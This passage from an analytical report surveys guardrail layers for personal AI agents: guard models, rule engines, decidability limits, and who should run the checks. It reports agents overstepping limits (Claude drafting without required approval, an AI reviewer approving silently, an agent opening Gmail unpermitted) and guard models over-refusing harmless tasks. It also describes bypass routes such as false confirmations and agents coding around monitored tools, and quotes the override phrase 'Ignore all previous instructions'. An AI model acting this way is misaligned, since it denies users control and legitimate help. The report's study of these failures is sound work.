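| System | What the user provides | How it becomes a policy | What checks the action |
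|---|---|---|---|
| AirGapAgent | Ordinary language | No separate policy | A model |
| Conseca | Only the task | A model predicts it | Ordinary code |
| GAAP | Fixed options | The system uses the choice as it stands | Ordinary code and the user |
| FORGE | Ordinary language | A model translates it | Ordinary code |
| Progent | Structured rules | The system uses the rules as they stand | Ordinary code |
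| AgentSpec | Rules, including the user's own code | The system uses the rules as they stand | Code that a model generates from the policy |

A seller's wish, such as "don't share my address before I confirm", can go wrong at each stage. The seller may never think to express it. A model may translate it as "don't share my address" and lose the condition. The check may then miss the address if it is written in an unusual form.

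Michael and Roesner found that 12 of the 21 systems keep the user's effort low, 11 have formal policies, written in a precise language with defined rules, and 12 enforce their policies deterministically. They report that no system does all three, but their own lists include FORGE in all three, so it is safer to say that at most one does. They also found that only six systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and nobody had proved any system's enforcement code correct.

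The three aims conflict because someone has to state the rules precisely. Users who write formal rules themselves need to learn a rule language. Having a model write the rules takes little effort, but if the model mistranslates what the user wants, deterministic code will enforce the mistake as strictly as it would a correct rule. Showing the user a few examples of what the finished rule would block might catch such errors, but reviewing them would use up some of the effort saved.

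### A guard model with a chosen constitution

*Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps both the user's values and the check in ordinary language. A guard model, called the "superego agent" after Freud's term for the conscience, oversees another agent. The user selects one or more "constitutions", which are sets of principles such as a vegan lifestyle, Jewish dietary law or suitability for schoolchildren. The user also sets how strictly each one applies, from 1 (a gentle suggestion) to 5 (an absolute requirement). A prototype marketplace lets people publish constitutions and adapt each other's.

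A "universal ethical floor" applies whatever settings the user chooses. It serves as hard ethics, though its content is not simply the law. For this floor, Watson and colleagues drew on principles from an AI safety initiative in which some of them take part.

Before the agent carries out a plan, an enforcer intercepts it and passes it to the superego, which compares it with the floor and the chosen constitutions. The superego can let the plan proceed, block it, suggest a change, or ask the user to clarify. A clause for the keyboard seller might read:

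*Do not give anyone my home address until I have confirmed that this person may visit. A description that would let them find the building counts as the address. Adherence: 5.*

The second sentence covers descriptions such as "the grey tower opposite the station". The seller can write the clause in a minute without knowing how the agent's tools work. But the guard still has to judge whether a description identifies the building and whether the seller has actually confirmed, and a buyer's message could mislead it on either point.

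The dial suits some rules better than others. Someone who prefers vegan food but will eat cheese at a friend's dinner could reasonably choose 2. It's much less clear what a 3 would mean for the address. The guard might release it to a buyer who seemed trustworthy, or it might ask the seller more often.

In an informal test, Watson and colleagues gave an agent 28 constitutions for planning a picnic, and it referred to only a few of them. It also justified its choices with constitutions that did not exist, including a "Rawlsian" one, after the political philosopher John Rawls. In another informal test, they planted a clause telling the superego to answer requests on a certain topic with a poem about trees. The superego complied at first but began to refuse after users had activated the clause several times in a short period. Watson and colleagues see promise in this apparent suspicion of manipulation,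 but it is a drawback for users who want a firm rule, because the same clause produced different behaviour on different occasions.

On the HarmBench benchmark, which contains prompts that try to get harmful output from a model, the superego reduced the share of successful attacks from 9.1% to 2.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.7% to 0.025% for GPT-4o. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, with harmless ones for comparison, it raised the share of harmful tasks that Gemini refused from 52.6% to 99.4%.

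The superego also led to refusals of many harmless tasks. Gemini alone refused about 5% of them, compared with about 75% with the superego and about 50% after some tuning. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose from 2.3% to 52.3%. Watson and colleagues read 19 of the refusals with Sonnet and judged 11 justified, three debatable and five clearly mistaken. One refusal they considered justified was of a request to use gift cards to get into an email account and buy electronics.

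The superego's instructions were then revised, in part to have it assume that a user with access to an account is allowed to use it. With Sonnet, the refusal rate fell to 2.27% for harmless tasks and was 96.6% for harmful ones. The paper's headline figure of 100% for harmful tasks comes from an earlier version, so no single version achieved both 100% and 2.27%. The revisions were based on mistakes from the same benchmark that produced the final scores, so the superego might refuse more often on tasks it had not been tuned for.

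In one of the harmful tasks that got through, the agent had to check a clinic's emails for people seeking illegitimate prescriptions and confirm by email the prescriptions that had been paid for. The superego misclassified this as fraud prevention. Watson and colleagues think it may not have had information about the agent's tool for sending emails. A guard model therefore needs accurate information about what the agent can do, as well as good values.

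Nearly everyone would condemn the harmful tasks in these benchmarks, which include fraud, harassment and cybercrime. Watson and colleagues ran both benchmarks with the universal floor as the superego's constitution. The results are fairly good evidence that adding a second model makes an agent refuse more of what most people reject. They provide no evidence that the superego can follow a particular user's values, for example by keeping honey out of a vegan's shopping basket, or that it treats a 3 differently from a 5. The paper outlines an experiment of this kind, with a shopping agent for someone who has a severe nut allergy, but reports no results.

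### Rules that code can apply

Deterministic systems replace the guard's judgement with conditions that code can test. In AgentSpec, by Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun, a rule has a trigger, a predicate (a condition that is either true or false) and an enforcement action. The seller's wish would look like this:

- **Trigger.** The agent is about to send a message on Marketplace.
- **Predicate.** The message contains the stored home address, and there is no record that the seller has confirmed a visit by this recipient.
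- **Enforcement.** Hold the message and ask the seller.

Unlike the rehabilitation robot's SLEEC rule about medical data, this rule applies even if the agent discloses the address without being asked. Progent, by Tianneng Shi and colleagues, also uses rules about tool calls, the structured commands an agent uses to send a message or make a payment. Michael and Roesner describe its rules as flexible within a fixed structure, with a choice of three responses to a violation. AgentSpec lets users include their own code in a rule, which allows almost any policy, but few people selling a keyboard could write that code.

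Unlike an instruction, such a rule doesn't weaken as the conversation gets longer, but it would miss the grey tower, and perhaps even a street number written out in words.

A designer could run the code and the guard model together, with the code checking for the exact address and the guard checking for descriptions of it. As with a layer that predicts its user's preferences, the combination is safest if the guard can add blocks but not remove them, although the user then gets mistaken refusals from both.

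### Rules about sequences

The predicate above depends on a record of an earlier event. Many rules also depend on such records, so a check limited to the proposed action can't apply them.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may read a company database and email outsiders. Each step is harmless alone, but together they can leak the database. A personal agent can cause the same problem. For example, a user might let an agent read letters from a clinic to put appointments in the calendar, and also let it email their employer about absences. If the agent writes that the user will miss Tuesday's meeting because of an appointment at a fertility clinic, it has taken two permitted steps but broken a rule that the user surely had in mind.

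Information-flow labels would catch this example, since the label on the letter would follow its contents into the email, but they wouldn't help enforce a spending limit. If the user allows purchases of up to $100 for a repair, and the agent orders two $60 parts separately, each order is within the limit but the total is not. The layer has to keep a record of the first order to check the second correctly.

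Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a function of the agent's identity, its path so far, the action it proposes, and shared records about other agents. The function returns the probability that the action would violate the policy. An ordinary permission is a special case that depends only on the agent and the type of action. The shared records matter when several agents work together, because two agents can each follow their own rules and still pass on information that had to stay separate.

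Their framework combines the probabilities from several policies, p₁ to pₙ, into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If one policy gives an email a 0.2 probability of violation and another gives it 0.5, the combined score is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. This is the probability of breaking at least one policy only if the two violations are independent. If every email that breaks the first policy also breaks the second, the true probability is 0.5. For most rules, the checking layer can keep a few running facts, such as the number of steps, the most sensitive data the agent has read, and whether anyone has approved an action, instead of rereading the whole history at each step.

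The paper contains no experiments. One of its example rules blocks a high-risk agent from taking any external action unless a human approval appears somewhere earlier in the path. Read literally, the rule would let a seller's approval of one buyer's visit count for the next buyer too, which is much the same fault as in Muse's "Allow Always". The rule would need to require approval for the same person and the same kind of disclosure.

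Kamath and colleagues built a system called Agent-C that can express this link. Its rules describe what must happen before or after a given tool call. The seller's wish could take this form, slightly simplified:

Before(send_message(to = b, text = m), contains(m, home_address), action_confirmed(visitor = c), b == c)

In words, the agent may send person b a message m containing the home address only if a confirmation has already been recorded for a visitor c, and b and c are the same person. A confirmation for one buyer therefore doesn't allow the agent to send the address to another.

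Agent-C keeps a list of every tool call so far, with its inputs and results. When the model proposes a new call, Agent-C provisionally adds it to the list and translates the list and the rules into a logical formula. A solver, a program that searches for ways to make a formula true, determines whether the agent could still comply with every rule after making the call. If it could, the call goes ahead; otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another, which might be a request for the seller's confirmation. If the model's internal probabilities are accessible, Agent-C can steer the model while it is still writing the call, but commercial models have to be prompted again.

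The guarantee depends on the confirmation being genuine. In the experiments, the agent itself called action_confirmed, the tool that recorded the user's approval. A buyer who convinced the model that the seller had agreed could therefore get it to record a false confirmation, and the rule would then allow the agent to share the address. For a real seller, the record should come from the seller's own tap, not from the agent.

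With Agent-C, agents followed the written policy in every shop and airline task, including those with manipulative customers. This was expected because Kamath and colleagues prove that Agent-C never lets through a call that breaks its rules. The agents also didn't become less useful, which is the more informative result. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks they completed without breaking the policy.

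| Model and setting | Policy in the instructions only | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 38.0% | 42.8% |

Part of the gain comes from the scoring, because an agent that finished a task by breaking the policy got no credit. Kamath and colleagues also compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, a guard model that reads the policy in English. With the open model Qwen3-32B, agents followed the shop's policy in 38% of ordinary tasks without any layer, 77% with DynaGuard and 84% with AgentSpec. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and rules written by AgentSpec's designers might have worked better. On the airline tasks, agents completed 38.7% within the policy with AgentSpec, slightly more than the 35.8% with Agent-C. The average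 task took 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without a layer.

Few users could write the rule above, so Kamath and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to translate the shop's policy into Agent-C's language. An agent running on a small model, Qwen3-8B, got the same scores with these rules as with the handwritten ones. This suggests a way to give users formal, deterministically enforced policies with little effort on their part. But the shop's policy was carefully written, and a model translating "I don't want people just turning up" would have to guess much more.

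Agent-C can also express duties, such as notifying the seller after giving a buyer the address. Duties are harder to enforce than prohibitions because Agent-C can block a message but can't make the model send one. If the model ends the session with a duty outstanding, Agent-C can only report an error. A designer who needs the seller to know should have ordinary code send the notice instead of relying on the agent.

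### Which rules can software enforce exactly?

A perfect check would block every forbidden action and let every permitted one through. A check can easily do the first by blocking everything. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows when software can do both.

Their main theorem concerns a guard that inspects a model's output before anyone uses it. If the model can produce any finite text, a perfect guard exists exactly when the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can correctly determine, for any text and in finite time, whether the policy forbids it. For example, a ban on certain phrases is decidable because a program can search the text and stop at the end. The same limit applies to guard models because they are also programs.

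Other policies are undecidable, such as a ban on programs that would delete the user's files. A guard that could recognise all such programs could also determine whether any given program, M, ever finishes. The guard would be given a new program that runs M without touching the files and then deletes them. This new program deletes the files if and only if M finishes, so the guard's verdict would show whether M finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

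A layer that monitors the program while it runs can wait until the program is about to delete a file and stop it then, so it doesn't have to make this prediction. Amer and colleagues show that such a monitor can be perfect if somebody has listed the harmful actions and the monitor can observe and stop every action. The second condition is hard to meet because, as Kaptein and colleagues point out, an agent that can write code might write its own function for sending emails and bypass the tool that the layer monitors.

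For some rules that a user might want, the position is as follows:

| Rule | Can software enforce it exactly? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never send a message containing this exact address | Yes | Code can search any message and finish |
| Never send this exact address to a buyer before the seller confirms | Yes | Code can search the message and the record of confirmations |
| Never delete a file | Yes, at the moment of deletion | The layer can stop the command if it controls every route to the files |
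| Never pass on a program that would delete files if someone ran it | No | A perfect check would solve Turing's problem |
| Never state anything false about arithmetic | No | No algorithm can sort all true statements from all false ones |
| Never send anything that would let a buyer find the building | Not settled by the theorems | Nobody has defined which messages would do so |

Checking an agent's actions instead of its text helps a great deal with payments and deletions but much less with messages, because the harm in a message lies in its content. A monitor can detect that the agent is about to send a message, but it still has to evaluate the text. This limitation matters for personal agents, since much of what they do is write to people.

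The last row of the table is the one most sellers would care about. Amer and colleagues have a theorem about messages that lead a recipient to do harm, but it assumes a recipient who carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They say it is not a theorem about persuading people. Real messages also have a maximum length, and for any such limit a perfect guard exists in principle, even if it is just an enormous list of forbidden messages, but nobody could write that list. Whether "the grey tower opposite the station" identifies the building depends on how many grey towers there are and what the buyer already knows.

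For an undecidable policy, every guard misjudges infinitely many texts, and one that blocks every forbidden text also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. Most of the misjudged texts may be ones that nobody would ever write, and the theorem sets no minimum error rate for ordinary use. A guard could make a mistake only once in a million ordinary messages, but an attacker will look for the texts it gets wrong.

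Amer and colleagues recommend expressing a rule about what a message means as a maximum error rate for a specified kind of use and attacker. A provider might promise that its guard misses no more than one in a thousand descriptions of a user's home in ordinary sales chats, and give a separate figure for chats with buyers who are trying to extract such a description. The provider could still guarantee that the exact address will not leave through Marketplace before the layer has recorded the seller's confirmation.

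## Should the provider, the user or every party run the layer?

A guarantee about the home address is worth little to a seller who can't check that the provider keeps it. Meta runs Muse, the component that monitors it and the log of what it did, so Robb had to go through the activity with Meta to find out what his own permission covered. The same check could instead run on Robb's phone, or every party to the sale could run a copy of it. The three arrangements compare as follows:

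| | Centralised | User-side | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose interests does the layer serve? | The provider's, which often match the user's | The user's | Those that the parties agree to protect |
| Who sees the data? | The provider | Only the user, if the layer runs on their own device | Every party that checks the action |
| Who can switch it off? | The provider | The user | No party can do so for the others |
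| How fast are updates? | Fast, since one change reaches everyone | As fast as each user installs them | Slow, since all parties have to adopt the same rules |
| How far can users personalise it? | As far as the provider's settings allow | As far as their skill and patience allow | Very little, since the rules have to be common |
| Do hard limits hold for everyone? | Yes, on that service, if the provider is honest | No, since a user can remove them | Yes, for everyone who takes part |
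| What does it cost? | Little per user | Computing and upkeep for each user | A check for each party, and compatible software for all |
| Who answers for mistakes? | Mainly the provider, though its terms may say otherwise | The user or the layer's maker, which is disputed | The party whose agent acted, with the record as evidence |

### The case for the provider

A provider can see patterns that no single user can. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a financial company with one agent that advises on deals, another that trades, and a rule against passing information between them. If the advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then gives the trading agent a task, the two may break the rule together even though each stayed within its own permissions. Only a check with access to both agents' records can detect this.

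The same could be true of a marketplace. Someone who asks for an address looks like any other buyer to each seller's own layer, but the platform could detect that this person had asked forty sellers in one evening.

Providers can also learn from more failures. In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) studied how an agent failed at command-line tasks, wrote rules to address the failures, and tested them. In one typical failure, the agent started a server, confirmed that it worked and finished, but the server shut down when the agent's session ended. The rule for this case told the agent to restart the server so that it would keep running, and then to test it again. The table shows the results for 14 tasks that their rules applied to, with two attempts at each.

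| What the agent received | Successful attempts out of 28 |
|---|---|
| No rules | 11 (39%) |
| Rules written from observed failures | 17 (61%) |
| General advice to review its work, at the same moments | 10 (36%) |
| An instruction to verify every result | 11 (39%) |
| An instruction to reconsider every solution | 12 (43%) |

Interrupting the agent at the right moment helped only if the message described what was about to go wrong. To find the right messages, Agarwal and Jain evaluated 13 earlier configurations and dropped several broad rules that seemed to break tasks. Few users would do that much work to have an agent sell a keyboard.

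This supports the argument from expertise only indirectly, because the rules concerned reliability rather than ethics. The sample was also small, and the advantage over general advice fell just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.061). Agarwal and Jain work for Failproof AI, and two of the three people who wrote Kaptein and colleagues' paper also work for a vendor, so both papers come from people with an interest in selling such controls. Still, a company with millions of users will plausibly discover more ways for a sale to go wrong than any one of those users.

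### The case for the user

The company that knows most about how sales go wrong may also have a financial interest in their outcome. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) distinguish a representative, such as a lawyer, who acts for one client, from a go-between, such as a matchmaker, who deals with both sides. They regard today's platforms as self-serving go-betweens that set the terms on which people deal with each other, and they expect agents run by platforms to do the same.

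In one of their examples, which is close to the keyboard sale, eBay prohibits users from sharing contact information through its platform and looks for attempts to do so. Such a rule protects a seller from strangers, but it also stops buyers and sellers from trading outside the platform, where eBay earns nothing. A seller whose message is blocked can't tell which purpose the rule served.

Kapoor and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as agents learn more about their users. A provider could use that knowledge to steer people towards its own or its advertisers' products, and people would find it hard to leave an agent that had learned about them over several years. Guardrails would also let a company enforce its own rules in advance "irrespective of those rules' legitimacy".

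*The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) argues that an agent can favour its platform without giving obviously bad advice. The agent makes many small choices that its user never sees, such as which options to consider and which provider to use by default. Slight biases in these choices can add up, even if each step appears to benefit the user. In a sale, the agent might answer some buyers first and suggest the platform's own payment service. A layer that checked each message against a privacy policy would not detect this bias.

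Both papers propose an agent that works only for the user. Kapoor and colleagues would run it on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. A smaller step would be to add a user-side layer on top of Meta's agent. That layer could withhold an address but could not recover a good offer that the agent had never shown the user.

Even this smaller step is difficult when the provider hosts the agent. Kaptein and colleagues point out that anyone who doesn't control where an agent runs may only receive its logs afterwards, when they can detect a violation but not prevent it. Like Muse, OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, run on dedicated cloud computers, according to Sataua. A provider could have its agent ask the user's layer for permission before each action. But if the agent could skip asking, its compliance would be voluntary, which Kaptein and colleagues don't count as enforcement.

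User-side protection may also be unequal. In Project Deal, an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, agents traded real goods on behalf of 69 employees for a week. Employees with stronger models got better results, and those with weaker models didn't notice their disadvantage. Layers could differ in the same way, since one person might have a carefully maintained set of rules and another a free program that nobody had updated for a year. Kapoor and colleagues want broad public access to computing power and to models that platforms don't own, along with open standards and market regulation. Their position paper includes no test of whether a user-run agent would protect people better.

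### Checks by every party

A layer that serves only its owner does not protect the other parties to a deal. For example, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, publishes safeagents, a tool that runs on the owner's side and blocks an agent's unsafe tool calls. But the owner can turn it off, and the other parties get no record to check.

The alternative is to check actions at the point where one party's agent affects another party. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, tested such a protocol, CoordX. Each action is an entry in a record that all parties hold, and its author signs it digitally. A short document that accompanies the record, called a type, contains the rules for valid entries. Each party's software applies these rules independently and rejects any entry that breaks them. The rules are deterministic checks on details such as which tool an agent has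 called and what happened earlier in the record.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested the protocol in a simulated town of ten agents, all running on a Grok model from xAI. The agents could talk, work and vote, but they could also punch, intimidate or rob each other and set fire to buildings. The researchers modelled the town on an earlier simulation by the company Emergence AI. They chose Grok as the hardest case because a town of Grok agents in that simulation turned extremely violent and all ten died within four days.

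In the first three studies, one honest program ran the town and checked every action. When the rules blocked all four kinds of crime, no crime took place in any of the eight runs, although the agents made 124 attempts. Signing every action without blocking any made no meaningful difference.

Punishing an agent after an action was less effective than refusing the action. In the third study, the signed record proved 36 of 39 reported crimes, while witnesses proved 21 of 50 in another version of the town. But one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Anchor, whose profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", treated a report in its written reasoning as more conflict, not as a drawback. An audit trail that identifies the offender is therefore a poor substitute for a check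 before the action, at least for an agent with instructions like these.

### What happened when the host cheated

Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary central guard with an ordinary log could have produced the same results in those three studies. In their fourth study, they removed the trusted program and divided the agents among three organisations, A, B and C, with Anchor in C.

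In half of the 20 runs, C hosted the town, so it ran the only guard, kept the only log and judged every complaint. In the other half, each organisation ran its own check, and an action took effect only if the other two organisations accepted it. In each group, C was honest in five runs and cheated in the other five.

C cheated according to a script. It let its own agents commit crimes and deleted those crimes from its log. Every four simulated hours, it also had one of its agents falsely accuse one of A's or B's agents of intimidation.

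| Who checked the actions? | Was C honest? | Crimes that took effect | Attempts refused | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C alone | Yes | 0 | 69 | None made |
| C alone | No | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
| Every organisation | Yes | 0 | 88 | None made |
| Every organisation | No | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

An honest host prevented crime as well as the shared record did. Under the cheating host, Anchor committed all 71 crimes, and 39 of the victims were fellow members of C, the host's own organisation. Agents of all three organisations filed 42 complaints, and the host upheld none.

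These figures largely follow from the design. If C has no say over its own agents' actions, it can't simply approve them, and if it judges every complaint, it can rule against anyone it chooses. Hyland-Wood and colleagues listed these outcomes in advance as checks that the experiment was working. The script set the number of false reports at 11 in each of five runs.

Their actual predictions were that the agents of A and B would respond to a cheating host by giving up complaining or by striking back, and both were wrong. These agents filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, and they tried to harm C's agents no more often than under an honest host. Nobody proposed expelling any of C's agents, although the town's rules allowed it. This is arguably the most useful finding for someone choosing an agent, because it suggests that an agent may keep trusting a dishonest provider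 even when it can see evidence of the dishonesty.

The study has other limits. It used a single model, and nearly all the trouble came from one character. Only one organisation cheated, and it never abused its power to refuse consent. Since each action needed the consent of both other organisations, C could have blocked everything A and B tried to do. No agent attacked the protocol, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues didn't measure how much useful activity such rules would prevent. Two of the three researchers designed the protocol and all three designed its system of rules, though they registered each study in advance and published all their code and data.

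### The home address under each arrangement

Suppose that a seller's agent drafts a reply containing the home address at the first enquiry, before the seller has confirmed any visit.

Under centralised enforcement, the message passes through the provider's layer, which can hold it back. This protects every seller on the service, including those who have never thought about the matter. But the provider sees the address and the whole conversation, and it interprets the seller's permission. If the provider counts "Allow Always" as confirmation, the message goes out, which seems to be roughly what happened to Robb.

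With user-side enforcement, the seller's own program would hold the message until the seller tapped to approve this particular buyer. That works if the agent runs on the seller's device. If it runs in the provider's cloud, the draft may never pass through the seller's program. The seller could still tell the agent only the neighbourhood and send the address personally once a visit was certain. This is simple and doesn't need the provider's cooperation, though the seller has to do part of the agent's job. It fails if the provider already has the address from another source. The seller's friends might have supplied it. Krištopaitytė warns that Meta's 3.9 billion users could all add to what Muse remembers about their friends, family and contacts.

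Shared enforcement works well for the visit but badly for the address, because a party needs a copy of an entry to check it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues note that any private data in an entry therefore go to everyone. The buyer's software would reject the premature reply only after the address had reached the buyer's device. A rule can keep secrets out of a field that accepts only fixed values, such as a list of neighbourhoods, but not out of an ordinary chat message.

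A designer could use the shared record only for the appointment and leave out the address. A pickup would count as agreed only after the seller had signed an entry with their own key, which the agent could not access. The buyer's phone would then have shown the visit to Robb's building as unconfirmed, and the buyer might have stayed at home. Under the other two arrangements, the buyer would have to trust Meta or the seller to provide that protection.

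None of the three arrangements easily handles "Yep I'm here!", a message of a permitted type whose only fault was that it was false. Hyland-Wood and colleagues say that their rules can't be used to check what a permitted message means to its readers, and that agents in their town could still mislead each other. A guard model with access to Robb's location might have caught the message, but whoever ran that model would have to know where Robb was.

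### Who answers for the layer's mistakes?

EXOSOUL's researchers also argue on the University of L'Aquila's project website that giving control to users would help to solve liability problems with autonomous systems by "readdressing responsibility to users according to their specified ethics".

In simple cases this seems fair. A seller who tells the layer to give the address to anyone who agrees on a price can hardly blame the software's maker when it gives a buyer the address. But the exoskeleton was supposed to infer most preferences, and people have not "specified" a preference that software has guessed for them.

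*Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?* (Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to test the claim. It uses a version of meaningful human control, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons, that has two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people. The second, tracing, requires its behaviour to lead back to at least one person who understands the technology and its social significance, and who can therefore reasonably answer for what it does. That person need not be in control when things go wrong. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car but is responsible for having chosen to drink and drive.

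Kuilman and colleagues turn these conditions into four requirements for personal assistants. The table compares them with the keyboard sale as Robb describes it.

| Requirement | The keyboard sale |
|---|---|
| The user knows what the assistant must do and must not do | Robb did not know that "Allow Always" covered his address |
| The user can understand what the assistant is doing and ask about it | He learned what had happened only late that night |
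| The user or someone else can observe its decisions and intervene | Muse asked him nothing about the sale until the buyer was already there |
| The user knows where a course of action is heading and what its consequences are | He thought that answering enquiries did not include inviting a buyer over |

If this account is right, Robb had little meaningful control, even though he chose the setting himself. Kuilman and colleagues stress that the theory requires someone to be in control, but not necessarily the user. In their example, an assistant leaves out a flight that would get its user somewhere quickly, because other people's preferences outweigh the user's. Such an assistant might be under meaningful control, but not the user's. Similarly, Muse could have been under Meta's control throughout.

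Kuilman and colleagues come close to EXOSOUL's position on one point. They think a user may be more at fault when an assistant is highly personalised, because the user has shaped what it does, while the designer is more likely to be responsible for the faults of an impersonal one. But they deny that paying for a service and accepting its licence agreement makes a person capable of carrying responsibility.

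Personalisation can even reduce that capacity. An assistant might act on what its user would want if they had more time and better information. Its choices could be better than the user's own, but the user would find them harder to understand and so harder to correct. If the assistant instead acted on the user's current wishes, the user could follow its reasons more easily but might get stuck in poor routines.

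It therefore seems reasonable to hold users responsible for instructions that they understood and could have withdrawn in time. The provider would be responsible for an unclear prompt or a wrong guess about the user's preferences, and whoever supplied the layer would be responsible if it failed to apply a clear rule. If any setting were enough to transfer responsibility to users, the easiest way for producers to avoid liability would be to add a vague prompt and have users tap it.

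EXOSOUL's argument also leaves out the buyer, who made a wasted trip and had no part in any agreement between Robb and Meta. Such an agreement doesn't determine what either of them owes the buyer.

Shared enforcement doesn't settle who is to blame either, but it makes the facts easier to establish. Hyland-Wood and colleagues argue that courts, contracts and regulators will still have to deal with the organisations behind the agents, and will need evidence to do so. A signed record that each party holds would show who confirmed what and when. A central log shows this only if its owner hasn't tampered with it, and the cheating host in their simulation did tamper with its log.

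### A common floor with the user's rules above it

The three arrangements can work together. Hyland-Wood and colleagues suggest a guard on each agent along with shared rules between agents. Autili and colleagues assign hard ethics to producers and soft ethics to users. Watson and colleagues' superego agent similarly puts a universal floor beneath the constitutions each user selects.

The simplest way to combine layers is to let an action go ahead only if all of them allow it. Users can then add restrictions but can't remove anyone else's. For the keyboard sale, a hybrid might look like this:

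| Who runs the check? | Rule | Who can change it? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | No address goes to an account that is under investigation for fraud | The provider, within the law |
| The seller | No address goes to anyone before I confirm their visit | The seller |
| The seller and the buyer | No pickup counts as agreed until both people have signed | Both sides together |

Having every party run the layer puts each rule with the party best placed to apply it. The provider knows about complaints from other sellers, the seller knows who is welcome, and the buyer can check for an appointment before setting out.

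The disadvantage is that mistakes accumulate. If three layers each wrongly and independently stop 5% of acceptable messages, together they stop 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The user may also struggle to find out which layer was responsible. And a provider that hosts the agent would still have to allow the seller's rule to be placed on the message's path. That is one reason Kapoor and colleagues want open standards and regulation instead of relying on goodwill.

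Deciding who sets the floor is harder. The law is the obvious candidate, since legislators answer to the public and companies mostly don't. But the law barely covers many things an agent does, such as telling a small lie to a buyer, and Autili and colleagues note that hard and soft ethics can be impossible to separate. If the provider fills the gaps, Kapoor and colleagues' objection applies again, because the company can present its commercial rules as safety rules. If researchers fill them, as Watson and colleagues did, the floor may be well meant, but the people subject to it never agreed to it.

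If every party runs the layer, the parties must openly decide what it forbids, but sharing enforcement doesn't settle what they should choose. Hyland-Wood and colleagues write that the rules "remain a social choice" and that the parties must agree on them. This was easy in the town they used, because its designers had already labelled four tools as crimes. When they tested rules that tolerated some crime, they took the limits from Australian crime statistics. There are no such labels or statistics for how firmly an agent may bargain.

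The floor can matter a great deal when agents bargain. Kuilman and colleagues point out that if every agent negotiates greedily for its own user, people may be worse off overall and some may bear most of the harm. A floor could require agents to consider the other side's welfare. That might make them less effective for their users, and it would also let users excuse a bad decision by saying it had served the greater good. Kuilman and colleagues do not resolve this, and ask who gets to decide an assistant's duties.

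One workable test is whom a rule protects. The user should be able to change a rule that protects only the user, but should not be able to act alone to remove one that protects other people. By this test, the seller can choose between a café and the front door, while a rule against falsely telling buyers that someone is at home belongs in the floor. To add another rule to the floor, a provider would have to name the people it protects, which would be difficult if the rule's main purpose were to keep trade on the provider's platform. The test is less helpful for the home address if the seller lives with someone else, because it is that person's address too.

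## How much control do users have in practice?

A seller who wants an agent to follow their own rules has to start with the settings the agent's maker provides. In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested these settings on five commercial agents, three from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. They gave the chatbots access to a Gmail account set up for the experiment and the desktop agents access to a folder of files. Under each setting, they tried tasks such as sending an email, then withdrew the permission and tried again.

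| Agent | What the user could set | What Michael and Roesner found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, a chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Under "Needs approval", an AI reviewer sometimes approved actions without telling the user |
| Claude Cowork, which works with files on the user's computer | Approve or refuse access when the agent asks | The user could not withdraw access to files in a session that already had it |
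| ChatGPT in chat mode | Approve or refuse each action that needs permission | The user could not approve anything in advance |
| ChatGPT in agent mode, which controls a remote browser | Nothing | The agent freely did things that needed permission elsewhere, such as opening Gmail |
| Codex, a coding agent | Approve actions personally or turn on an AI reviewer | The reviewer was off by default, but once on it covered every tool in the session |

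Michael and Roesner had set creating email drafts to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without asking. The browser's log marked the action as not requiring approval. When they asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. The setting is supposed to leave that decision to the user, even though a draft does little harm until somebody sends it and a person who asks for an email presumably wants one written. The user also could not turn the AI reviewer off without giving up the tool.

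A new session in Claude Cowork started without the permissions granted in earlier ones. Old sessions stayed in the app's history, however, and still had their access when the user reopened them, although the app's warning suggested otherwise. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, users could permanently withdraw this access only through the operating system's controls, where these existed, or by uninstalling the app.

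An AI check could also make an agent stricter than its user wanted. Michael and Roesner asked ChatGPT to send an email containing the words "Ignore all previous instructions", a phrase common in prompt injections. ChatGPT refused, citing OpenAI's safety checks, even though the phrase came from the user.

These agents are closed products that change quickly, so the findings describe them as they were in mid-2026. Michael and Roesner reproduced Claude's unannounced approvals at least three times in June and July and told Anthropic about them on 2 July. They mention no fix in their paper, though they cite pages they visited as late as October.

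A user may not be able to tell whether a setting works. Chen (2026), in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*, reported on 30 November that users were suing the AI company Perplexity over Comet, its browser with a built-in agent. The dispute is about whether the setting that controls access to a user's browsing history worked.

### Sentinel and the User Alignment Critic

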